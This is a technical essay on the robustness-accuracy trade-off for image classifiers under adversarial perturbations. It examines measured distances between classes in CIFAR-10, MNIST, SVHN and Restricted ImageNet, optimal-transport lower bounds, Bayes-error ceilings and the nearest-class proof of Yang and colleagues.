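# Can image classifiers be both robust and accurate when the perturbation radius is far below the distance between images?

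## The objection, its terms and the four questions inside it

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, hardly noticeable to a person, that an adversary picks to make the classifier give a wrong label. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way fail on such changes almost every time. Researchers can train networks that resist them better, but these networks usually label ordinary images less accurately, and researchers have disputed since 2018 whether that loss is unavoidable. The main argument that it is avoidable is that the changes under study are much smaller than the gap between any two benchmark images of different classes, so one classifier could in principle correctly label every image and everything near it.

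### Distances, accuracy and adversarial training

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, here pixel values between 0 and 1. For example, a grey image of three pixels might be (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) and an altered copy (0.23, 0.46, 0.90). The changes are 0.03, −0.04 and 0. The l-infinity distance between the two images is the size of the largest single change, 0.04. The l2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0²) = 0.05. The perturbation radius, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the adversary may make, measured in a stated norm (a way of measuring size). At a radius of 0.04, the adversary may use this altered copy under the l-infinity norm but not under the l2 norm. The ball around an image is the set of all images within the radius.

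The two distances are similar for three pixels but differ greatly for real images. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image. The usual l-infinity radius for CIFAR-10 is about 8/255, or 0.031, and changing every number in an image by that much gives an l2 distance of about 1.72. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) mostly uses an l2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Although 0.14 is larger than 0.031, it is far smaller than the l2 distance of 1.72 that the l-infinity adversary can reach.

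Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. For a classifier f and n test images x with labels y:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\, f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon \,\right]$$

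Some papers call robust accuracy "astuteness". The label has to be correct as well as stable. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly stable but is correct only on images of cats. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the adversary can leave the image unchanged.

Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable for networks in general, so published figures bound it from above or below. An attack may miss some harmful perturbations, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Certified robust accuracy, the share of test images proved to be classified correctly under every allowed perturbation, is a lower bound. Many such proofs use the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If that constant is 1 in the l2 norm and the score of the right class exceeds every other score by more than √2 times ε, no allowed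 perturbation can change the predicted class.

Adversarial training is the standard way to raise robust accuracy. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower a loss L, a numerical measure of error, on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst perturbation of each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(x_i+\delta,\, y_i;\, \theta)$$

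Adversarial training searches for a perturbation of each image in a batch that increases the loss, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images, and repeats. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The ordinary network reached 93.81% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under attack at radius 0.031. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 43.51% but lowered clean accuracy to 83.51%.

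### The claim and the objection to it

The ten-point loss is undisputed, but researchers disagree about whether it was avoidable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the loss "may in fact be an inevitable consequence" of the two goals. They supported this with an invented distribution, a random rule that generates inputs and their labels. In it, one large feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many other features are each weakly related to the label, but their average predicts it almost perfectly, and an adversary can reverse all of these relationships by changing each feature slightly. Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this distribution has at most 19% robust accuracy, no matter how much data it was trained on.

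Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) gave a simpler example in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the label alternates between consecutive segments of length ε. The Bayes-optimal classifier, the one with the highest possible clean accuracy, labels every input correctly but isn't robust on any of them. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, and no classifier has higher robust accuracy. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extended the result of Tsipras and colleagues to a broad family of distributions.

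Yang and colleagues answered these papers. (One of them, Hongyang Zhang, was also the first author of the 2019 paper.) They pointed out that in the example of Tsipras and colleagues the classes run into each other, because the faint features follow bell curves with no outer limit; in the line example the segments simply touch. Photographs of cats and trucks do not appear to be like that. Set out in steps, their objection runs:

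1. In the benchmark datasets, any two images with different labels lie more than twice the perturbation radius apart.
2. So the balls around differently labelled images do not overlap.
3. So some function gives the right label everywhere on all the balls.
4. So a classifier can have full clean accuracy and full robust accuracy together, and the trade-off is not necessary.

The move from 1 to 2 uses the triangle inequality. If an image is within ε of two others, those two are at most 2ε apart. Suppose the three-pixel image (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) is a cat and (0.50, 0.40, 0.80) is a dog. Their l-infinity distance is 0.30. Within a radius of 0.10, the first pixel ranges from 0.10 to 0.30 around the cat and from 0.40 to 0.60 around the dog, so no image is within the radius of both. At a radius of 0.20, the image (0.35, 0.45, 0.85) is within the radius of both, and any label for it is wrong for one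 of them. The robustness ratio is the radius divided by half the smallest distance between differently labelled points. Here it is 0.67 at the smaller radius and 1.33 at the larger. When it is above 1, no classifier can be robustly right on all points. Yang and colleagues use a related term, r-separation, for the property that any two inputs of different classes lie at least 2r apart.

A single close pair makes premise 1 false for a whole dataset, because benchmarks apply the same radius to every image. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) therefore proposes letting the radius vary from point to point. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) attributes some of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 to using a radius of 8/255 on images for which it is too large. But its method picks the radii during training, so a small radius may reflect the trained network's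 boundary as much as a real neighbour from another class. Yang and colleagues measured the distances directly and found premise 1 true on all four datasets they tried, apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

Getting from 2 to 3 requires only a rule that gives every image in a ball the label of the image at its centre and labels the remaining images arbitrarily. Yang and colleagues prove that a better-behaved function exists, with a small Lipschitz constant near the data. From this they conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" and comes from current training methods.

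Both positions still appear in recent work. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls the trade-off "fundamental". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents it as a theorem that holds for some distributions, which Yang and colleagues would not deny. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) treats it as a current difficulty in training robust networks.

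### Four questions inside "can be obtained together"

The difficulty is step 4. "A classifier can have both" may mean any of the following:

- **Existence.** Is there any function that is accurate and robust on the whole distribution, including images that nobody has collected yet?
- **Size.** Can a network of feasible size express such a function?
- **Learnability.** Can some algorithm find it from a feasible amount of data and computation?
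- **Training.** Do the methods that people actually use find it?

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, gave an early version of this list as four mutually exclusive explanations for why every known classifier was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, added the case in which a robust classifier exists but no efficient program can compute it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, separated data, computation and complexity in a similar way and noted that the explanations can hold at the same time. A yes to the training question would imply a yes to all the others, but the reverse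 does not hold.

The measured distances alone don't establish even that a robust and accurate classifier exists. The theorem of Yang and colleagues concerns the support of the distribution, the set of all inputs it can produce, but they measured distances only in finite datasets. They acknowledge this and reply that any close pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. That is a fair reason to expect high accuracy on those test sets, but a weaker reason to accept premise 1 for the distribution, because the smallest distance in a collection can fall but never rise as images are added. Several authors, including Nakkiran as well as Prach and Lampert, prefer to argue that such a classifier exists because human vision, in their view, is both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues had doubts about this argument too, since people score below machines on some benchmarks.

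Nakkiran gives an example in which a robust and accurate classifier exists but none of feasible size does. Each input is a string of zeros and ones plus one extra number. The label is a function of the string, but any program that predicts it noticeably better than guessing takes exponentially long. The extra number also reveals the label, being 0 for one class and, say, 0.1 for the other. An ordinary classifier reads this number and is always right. An adversary with an l-infinity radius of 0.1 can erase the difference, leaving only the slow computation. Yet any two inputs with different labels differ somewhere in the string, so they are at least 1 apart, ten times the radius, and steps 1 to 3 hold. Nakkiran concedes that a function this hard is unlikely to occur in nature, so the example refutes the inference but doesn't show whether images have this problem.

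A robust network of modest size may exist even if no learner can find it in reasonable time. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues build a task from two secret prime numbers. Anyone who knows the primes can write down a fast classifier that withstands very large perturbations. A learner sees only labelled examples. A modest number of them contains enough information to find a robust classifier, but doing so in reasonable time would break a standard cryptographic assumption. Adding a small coordinate that reveals the label, much as in Nakkiran's example, makes ordinary classification of the same inputs easy.

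Data can also be the obstacle. Prach and Lampert prove that for any number of training examples, there are tasks where a perfectly robust classifier exists and a simple linear rule has 100% clean accuracy, but every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy, barely above chance. This contradicts the reasoning, which they call "tempting", that training should be able to produce a robust classifier because networks generalize well and robust classifiers exist. The robust rule in their construction is an arbitrary lookup table with at least 64 times as many entries as there are training examples, so most entries never come up in training. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, show that with no limit on the classifier's complexity, the boundary of the most robust classifier stays close to the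 Bayes-optimal boundary when the radius is small. However, their proof for finite data requires a number of samples exponential in the number of pixel values, though fewer may be enough.

Finally, whether a robust classifier can be learned depends on the training algorithm. In practice, networks are trained by gradually adjusting their weights against perturbations found by a short search. Nakkiran allows that this procedure may fail even where robust networks exist. Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that the failure is in generalization. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was right under attack on about 93% of the training images but only 43.51% of the test images, a robust generalization gap of some 50 points. The network therefore came close to robust memorization, which means correctly classifying every training point and the whole ball around it. This doesn't show that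 a network of that size could do the same for the whole distribution. Tsipras and colleagues had already allowed that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier might exist for a given benchmark. They expected robust training to reduce accuracy even then, because current networks get part of their accuracy from fragile features. If so, the two camps disagree less about benchmark images than the titles of their papers suggest.

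### The label inside the ball

The objection also assumes that the true label is constant inside each ball. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two definitions of robust error that differ when this assumption fails. Under both, a classifier errs if it gives any perturbed image the wrong label. The "constant in the ball" definition takes the correct label to be that of the original image, while the "exact in the ball" definition uses the perturbed image's own true label. Benchmarks use the constant version because it can be scored without anyone labeling the perturbed images. Under that version, if the true label changes within the radius, even a classifier that labels every possible image correctly has robust errors.

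Distances between dataset images cannot rule out a change of true label inside a ball. The nearest truck in the dataset may be far from a given cat, while an image outside the dataset, much closer to the cat, already looks like a truck. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) describes attacks that search for such images, where the true label has changed but the classifier's answer has not. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, crafted some from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At an l-infinity radius of 0.3, people gave a new label to between 21% and 26% of them, even though balls of that radius do not overlap: Yang and colleagues found that the closest training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart. Yang and colleagues used a radius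 of only 0.1 for MNIST, however, and these results do not show that labels change at that radius, or at 0.031 on CIFAR-10. Steps 1 to 3 hold either way, because they only require every image in a ball to be assigned the label of its centre. But if the true label does change inside a ball, a classifier with perfect robust accuracy is wrong about some of the images in it.

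## Measured distances between images of different classes

Premise 1 of the objection is that differently labelled images lie more than twice the perturbation radius apart. Yang and colleagues checked this on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits, and Restricted ImageNet sorts part of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, into nine broad classes.

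### The nearest image of another class

For each training and test image, Yang and colleagues used an exact search to find the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance in the l-infinity norm. The table gives the smallest distance for the training images (train-train) and for the test images (test-train). The robustness ratio in the last column is twice the perturbation radius divided by the smallest train-train distance.

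| Dataset | Radius | Smallest train-train distance | Smallest test-train distance | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.29 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.66 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.06 |

All four ratios are below 1, so premise 1 holds for these collections. Yang and colleagues describe the distances as three to seven times the radius. That sounds roomier than it is, because two balls begin to overlap at a distance of twice the radius. (The range also leaves out Restricted ImageNet, where the distance is 36 times the radius.)

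Whether the radius is "far below" the distance between classes depends on the dataset. The largest workable radius is about 0.37 for MNIST, 0.11 for CIFAR-10, 0.09 for Restricted ImageNet and 0.05 for SVHN. The radius used for Restricted ImageNet is clearly far below this limit, but it is unusually small, and a radius of 0.031 would be 34% of the limit. The radii for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are a little over a quarter of their limits, so "far below" is still a fair description. The SVHN radius is two thirds of its limit, which is not far below. The radius of 0.3 that Tramèr and colleagues used on MNIST is 81% of the limit, and doubling the CIFAR-10 radius to 16/255 would bring it to 59%.

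These ratios depend on the closest pair in each dataset, but most images are much farther from the nearest image of another class. In SVHN, this distance averages 0.264 for training images, which would give a ratio of 0.23.

Yang and colleagues had to remove a few images to get these figures. One SVHN image appears twice in the training set, labelled "1" in one copy and "5" in the other. Another SVHN pair is very close because one of the two images clearly has the wrong label. In Restricted ImageNet, three photographs appear twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two more images are very noisy. If the duplicates are left in, the smallest distance between classes is zero in both datasets, and premise 1 is false.

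Removing these duplicates barely weakens the argument. Any classifier gets one copy of each duplicated image wrong even without an adversary, so the duplicates reduce clean accuracy and robust accuracy equally. The three duplicates in Restricted ImageNet account for three errors among 257,748 training images.

### The same measurement with shuffled labels

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues assigned the labels at random and measured the distances again. Each cell below gives the figure for the true labels, then for the random ones. The last column is the average distance from a training image to the nearest image with a different label.

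| Dataset | Twice the radius | Smallest train-train | Smallest test-train | Mean train-train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 / 0.231 | 0.812 / 0.290 | 0.990 / 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 / 0.125 | 0.220 / 0.098 | 0.479 / 0.476 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 / 0.012 | 0.110 / 0.102 | 0.264 / 0.259 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 / 0.000 | 0.224 / 0.000 | 0.492 / 0.485 |

They conclude that images of different classes lie further apart than images of the same class. The smallest distances support this, most clearly on MNIST, where the smallest distance between training images with different labels is more than three times as large with the true labels as with random ones. The average distances support it much less. On CIFAR-10, the average is less than 1% higher with the true labels than with random ones.

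The control also implies, though they do not say so, that steps 1 to 3 of the objection hold for CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels. This dataset still satisfies premise 1 at the usual radius, since 0.125 and 0.098 are both above 0.062. So does MNIST with shuffled labels. (SVHN fails on the train-train distance, and Restricted ImageNet fails because it contains copies of the same photograph, which can get different labels in the shuffle.) Some function therefore assigns every CIFAR-10 image, and the whole ball around it, its random label. Yet no learner can predict the random labels of new images correctly more than about 10% of the time, because the images carry no information about them.

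So the separation of a sample does not show that its labels can be learned, robustly or otherwise. This is consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues, which is only about whether a robust and accurate classifier exists. Ordinary networks learn the true labels of CIFAR-10, but these distances barely reflect whatever makes those labels learnable.

These distances are large partly because of the norm. The l-infinity distance between two CIFAR-10 images is the largest difference between any of their 3,072 corresponding pixel values, so a single pixel can make it large. Suppose each value had a 1% chance of differing by more than 0.2 between two unrelated images, independently of the others. The chance that none did would be 0.99 to the power 3,072, or about 4 in 100 trillion. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the real chance is higher, but unrelated photographs will still almost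 always be far apart in this norm. Even two copies of one photograph can be far apart if one is shifted sideways by a pixel, because every sharp edge moves. On MNIST most pixels are close to pure black or pure white, so two digits whose strokes differ in one place are almost 1 apart, the largest distance possible.

The l2 norm adds up all the differences between two images, so it is harder to inflate with one pixel. Yang and colleagues did not report l2 distances, but their l-infinity distances give a weak lower bound, because an l2 distance is never smaller than the l-infinity distance. CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are therefore at least 0.212 apart in l2. This guarantees that the l2 balls around them don't overlap up to a radius of 0.106, which is less than the 0.14 that Prach and Lampert mostly use. The true l2 distances must be far larger, since photographs differ in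 many pixels at once.

### Counting the errors that an adversary can force

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, provide some evidence in the l2 norm. They calculated how many errors an adversary can force on any classifier, rather than looking for the closest pair.

For each cat and dog whose balls overlap, an adversary can force any classifier to make one error, provided that no image is counted in two pairs. Suppose there are three cats, A, B and C, and three dogs, D, E and F. A's ball overlaps D's and E's, and B's ball overlaps E's. Pairing A with D and B with E uses no image twice, so the adversary can force two errors among the six images. If B's and E's balls did not overlap, both remaining overlapping pairs would include A, and a classifier could misclassify A and get the other five right.

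The general result uses optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to match one distribution to another. Matching a cat to a dog costs 0 if their balls overlap and 1 if they do not. If C is the lowest possible average cost and the two classes are equally common, then

$$\min_f\ \text{robust error}(f)=\frac{1-C}{2}.$$

The formula is exact when f can be any function, and it is a lower bound when f is restricted to a family such as networks of a given size.

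Bhagoji and colleagues applied it to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. From each dataset they took 2,000 training images from class 3 and 2,000 from class 7 (cats and horses in CIFAR-10). They computed all four million distances between images of the two classes, marked the pairs closer than twice the radius, and used a standard algorithm to find the matching with the most marked pairs.

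In the l-infinity norm, the bound was zero at all the usual perturbation radii. On CIFAR-10 it became positive only above 0.2, more than six times the usual radius. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it stayed at zero almost up to 0.5, the radius at which an adversary can turn any image into uniform grey.

In the l2 norm the bound became positive within the range they tested, and networks trained adversarially did worse than the bound, most of all on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training stopped converging at an l2 radius of about 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. It took a much larger l2 radius to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing on CIFAR-10 than on the other two, which Bhagoji and colleagues take as a sign that its classes are better separated. This is useful evidence that separation isn't peculiar to the l-infinity norm. However, it comes from a few thousand images,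 and cats and horses are easier to tell apart than cats and dogs. (They say that other pairs of classes gave similar results.)

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a shorter proof of the same formula, which they evaluated for CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, and for versions of these datasets with artificially altered images added. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends the approach with bounds based on the geometry of high-dimensional data.

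Yang and colleagues cite the results of Bhagoji's group and of Pydi and Jog as further evidence for their view, because the bounds on error are zero at typical radii. But on a finite sample, the bound is zero exactly when no two differently labelled images have overlapping balls, which the table of smallest distances already shows. The calculation adds information only when the bound is positive, because it then gives the number of unavoidable errors. Pydi and Jog stress their positive bounds, from which they conclude that complete accuracy under attack is impossible "even on the training set". This conclusion is compatible with Yang and colleagues' reading, because the bound depends on the radius and on whether the data include altered images.

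### From the sample to the support

In the published figures, the smallest distance falls as the number of pairs grows. In all four datasets, the smallest train-train distance is lower than the smallest test-train distance, and it is taken over more pairs. CIFAR-10 has about 1.1 billion differently labelled train-train pairs and 450 million differently labelled test-train pairs. Bhagoji and colleagues examined four million CIFAR-10 pairs from two classes and found none closer than about 0.4, while the full training set contains a pair at 0.212. Some of that difference comes from including the other eight classes.

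How quickly the distance falls depends on the number of independent directions in which images vary, say d. If classes touch, the chance that two random images of different classes lie within a small distance t of each other is roughly proportional to t to the power d. The number of pairs among n images grows as n², so the smallest distance shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-2/d}.$$

For the classes in CIFAR-10 to no longer be separated at the usual radius, the smallest distance between images of different classes would have to fall from 0.212 to 0.062, a factor of 3.4. This would take about 23 million images if d = 10, or 470 times as many as now, and 5 trillion if d = 30. If there is a real gap between the classes, the distance would never fall below it, however many images were added. 50,000 images are too few to show whether such a gap exists.

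Yang and colleagues found no close pairs in the test sets and infer that such pairs are rare. If 0.03% of new CIFAR-10 images lay within 0.062 of a differently labelled training image, a test set of 10,000 would contain at least one with 95% probability. The test set contained none, so the true share is probably below 0.03%. But this estimate covers only closeness to the 50,000 training images. A new photograph of a cat might be very close to a photograph of a dog that nobody has taken, and searching the training set would not reveal this.

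An artificial case shows how misleading a sample can be. Bhagoji and colleagues solved their formula for two classes normally distributed around μ and −μ, with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. The best possible accuracy on unperturbed inputs is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the length of μ. Under an l-infinity adversary, the same calculation applies after each coordinate of μ shrinks toward zero by the radius, or to zero if its magnitude is smaller than the radius.

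If μ has one coordinate of 2 and a hundred coordinates of 0.2, its length is √8, or 2.83, so the best clean accuracy is 99.8%. With a radius of 0.2, the adversary can reduce the hundred small coordinates to 0 and the large one to 1.8, so the best robust accuracy is 96.4%. No classifier achieves both, since the one with the best robust accuracy has a clean accuracy of 97.7%, and the one with the best clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of 89.8%.

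Yet in a sample of 50,000 points from this distribution, the closest pair from different classes would typically be about 2 apart. The robustness ratio would be about 0.2, lower than for CIFAR-10, and the transport bound would be zero, so measured distances would make this distribution look safer than CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues would answer, as they answered Tsipras and colleagues, that bell curves have no outer limit, so the supports are not separated. That is correct, and nothing here shows that photographs are distributed like bell curves, but if they were, the distances in a sample would not reveal it.

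The benchmarks are also cleaner than most data. In the published reviews of Yang and colleagues' conference paper, one reviewer objected that no real-world data have well-separated classes, because lighting and lenses vary and objects block one another. The reviewer raised the score after the authors responded, but wrote that some concerns remained. Yang and colleagues concede in the paper that some dogs may look like cats and that such pictures mostly do not occur in standard datasets. They also warn that curated benchmarks may give "a false sense of security".

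The reviewer's reasons don't quite fit this norm, because changes in lighting or framing usually increase the distance between images in pixel values. To break premise 1, two images would have to be nearly identical but have different correct labels, which is likely only when the images are ambiguous.

### Estimates of error from ambiguous labels

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, start from such pictures. Their example is a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. If the same image can carry either label, even the Bayes-optimal classifier is sometimes wrong. Its error rate is called the Bayes error:

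$$\text{Bayes error}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\,1-\max_k\, p(y=k\mid x)\,\right].$$

An image that is a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1 contributes 0.1.

Zhang and Sun treat robust training as ordinary training on a blurred distribution, in which each image's label is spread evenly over the ball around it. They prove that blurring never lowers the Bayes error. On two synthetic two-dimensional datasets, blurring at a radius of 0.15 raised it from 8.54% to 9.24% on one and from 5.39% to 9.66% on the other. They calculate an upper bound on certified robust accuracy by finding the most probable label at each point of the blurred distribution. They count an image as an error if it lies within the radius of a point where that label changes, then add the remaining uncertainty for the other images.

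For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one, the ceiling is 67.49%. The paper treats the closeness of this figure to the best published certified result, 62.84% in 2023, as support for the ceiling. The support is weak, because any ceiling above 62.84% would also have been consistent with that result.

The result conflicts with the measured distances, which show that 67.49% is not an upper limit on robust accuracy for the benchmark's own images. At 2/255, the robustness ratio of the CIFAR-10 training set is 0.07, so a function with 100% robust accuracy on all 50,000 images exists. Yang and colleagues also trained networks with access to the test images, and these networks classified almost all of those images correctly under attack at four times that radius.

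The two sides reach different answers because they make different assumptions about images that nobody has collected. Zhang and Sun prove in an appendix that the Bayes error is zero unless some input occurs with two different labels. No image in the CIFAR-10 training set has two labels, since the smallest distance between differently labelled images is 0.212. To get a positive robust error, Zhang and Sun replace the sample with a kernel density estimate, which is a sum of small clouds of probability, one around each image. Clouds of different classes can overlap even where the images do not. The overlap depends on the clouds' width, and 5,000 images per class give little information about the right width in a space of 3,072 dimensions. As the width shrinks to zero, the overlap disappears and the ceiling on robust accuracy at this radius rises to 100%.

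Zhang and Sun reply to Yang and colleagues that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, so some ambiguity is inevitable. They cite CIFAR-10H, in which people relabelled CIFAR-10 images and more than a third of the images did not receive a fixed label. This is good evidence that some CIFAR-10 images are ambiguous, but it doesn't support an accuracy ceiling as low as 67.49%. One careless annotator out of fifty is enough to prevent a fixed label, and such an image contributes only 0.02 to the Bayes error. Before blurring, Zhang and Sun estimate the Bayes error at between 3.1% and 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Most of the 32.5% error that they call irreducible for CIFAR-10 therefore comes from the blurring and from the band around the estimated boundary. Ambiguity in the image itself also lowers clean accuracy, so it creates a trade-off only if ambiguous images lie close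 to clear ones.

A stricter version of their bound uses something like the "exact in the ball" definition, which requires the classifier to predict every neighbour's own label correctly. Any image with an uncertain label then counts as a complete failure, even at a radius of zero, so the cat with probability 0.9 counts as one whole error instead of a tenth of one. On one of the invented datasets, this requirement reduced a network's measured robust accuracy from 84.24% to less than one in ten million, because with enough samples almost every point has some neighbour with an unexpected label. Zhang and Sun suggest that such drops may call for a different definition of robustness.

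One alternative is to require a correct answer for most perturbations rather than all. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) shows that ambiguity also limits this weaker kind of robustness, but only as much as it would limit full robustness at a much smaller radius.

The transport bounds on finite samples and the estimates from blurred densities therefore err in opposite directions when applied to photographs in general. The bounds are calculated as if the collected images were the only ones that exist, while the estimates are calculated as if each collected image were surrounded by others with the same label, out to a distance set by the width of the cloud. Deciding between them would require new images, labeled by people, that lie between the classes and are close to existing images in pixel values.

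## Proofs about whether a robust and accurate classifier exists

Yang and colleagues prove that if inputs with different labels are always at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at radius r. So a trade-off can be proved unavoidable only for distributions whose classes are closer than 2r. Some other proofs of vulnerability apply to separated classes, but they concern classifiers that make at least a few errors.

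### The nearest-class rule

Yang and colleagues prove their theorem by writing the classifier down. It assigns each input to the nearest class. Let $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ be the support of class i, and let $\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal{X}^{(i)})$ be the distance from x to the closest point of that support. Each class gets a score,

$$f_i(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal{X}^{(i)})}{r},$$

and the classifier picks the class with the lowest score.

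Each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. By the triangle inequality, moving from x to x′ changes the distance to a class by at most the length of the move, so the score changes by at most that length divided by r.

Every input also has a wide margin before it is perturbed. If x belongs to class y, its distance to that class and its score for it are both 0. Every other class is at least 2r away and has a score of at least 2.

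Now let an adversary move x by at most r. Each score changes by at most 1, so for every other class j

$$f_j(x')\ \ge\ f_j(x)-1\ \ge\ 1\ \ge\ f_y(x').$$

Class y still has the lowest score, and the rule is right everywhere in the ball. (Two scores can tie at 1 if the gap is exactly 2r and the adversary uses the whole radius. Any smaller radius rules this out.)

For example, suppose each input is a single number, cats occupy the interval from 0 to 0.2, and dogs occupy the interval from 0.6 to 1. The gap is 0.4, so r is 0.2. A cat at 0.2 has a cat score of 0 and a dog score of 0.4/0.2 = 2. If an adversary moves it to 0.35, the cat score rises to 0.15/0.2 = 0.75 and the dog score falls to 0.25/0.2 = 1.25, so the rule still classifies it as a cat. The classification changes only at 0.4, which is 0.2 from both classes.

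An input keeps its label under any perturbation smaller than its margin divided by twice the Lipschitz constant, which is 2/(2 × 5) = 0.2 in this example. The constant means little by itself, because multiplying both scores by ten would raise it to 50 and the margin to 20 without changing any label.

### The support and the sample

The rule needs the distance to every image that a class could contain, including images nobody has taken. When only a sample is available, the obvious substitute is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Yang and colleagues note that this classifier matches their rule only when the sample is infinite or the full set of images each class could contain is known.

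Suppose the training set contains cats at 0 and 0.05 and dogs at 0.6 and 0.9. The nearest-neighbour boundary is at 0.325, halfway between the closest cat and dog. A new cat at 0.2 is labelled correctly. If an adversary moves it to 0.35, it crosses the boundary, so the nearest-neighbour classifier labels it "dog", while the full rule labels it "cat".

How dense a sample would have to be follows from the same triangle inequality. Suppose a test image lies at distance s from the nearest training image of its own class. After a perturbation of size ε, it is at most s + ε from that image and at least 2r − ε from every image of another class. The nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore certain to be right if

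$$s < 2r-2\varepsilon.$$

If the smallest distance in the CIFAR-10 training set, 0.212, were the true gap between the classes, s would have to be below 0.15 at the usual radius. But the shuffled-label measurements imply that a typical CIFAR-10 image is a little under 0.48 from its nearest neighbour of any class, more than three times that limit. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so nearest neighbour could be right on many such images. Still, the theorem does not give a usable classifier for CIFAR-10, because the training images are too sparse to substitute for the supports. The theorem also does not limit the size of the network needed to compute the scores.

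### A strong noisy feature and many weak ones

In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the labels −1 and +1 are equally likely. One strong feature equals the label with probability 0.95 and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

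The proof requires an l-infinity radius of at least 2η, which is 0.06 here. The adversary subtracts 0.06 from every weak feature of a positive input and adds 0.06 to every weak feature of a negative one. After this change, the weak features of a positive input have a mean of −0.03, exactly like those of an unperturbed negative input, and the averaging rule classifies about 0.1% of inputs correctly.

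The same attack limits every other classifier. Let u be a classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature agrees with the label, and v its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature disagrees. Its clean error is 0.95u + 0.05v. After the attack, a positive input with a correct strong feature looks exactly like a clean negative input with a wrong strong feature. The classifier answers "negative" on a share 1 − v of such inputs, so it gets only a share v of the attacked ones right. By the same reasoning it gets a share u right when the strong feature is wrong, and so

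$$\text{accuracy under attack}=0.95\,v+0.05\,u.$$

High clean accuracy requires a small v, but high robust accuracy requires a large v. If the clean error is 1%, v is at most 0.2, which limits robust accuracy to 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has u = 0 and v = 1, so its clean and robust accuracy are both 95%.

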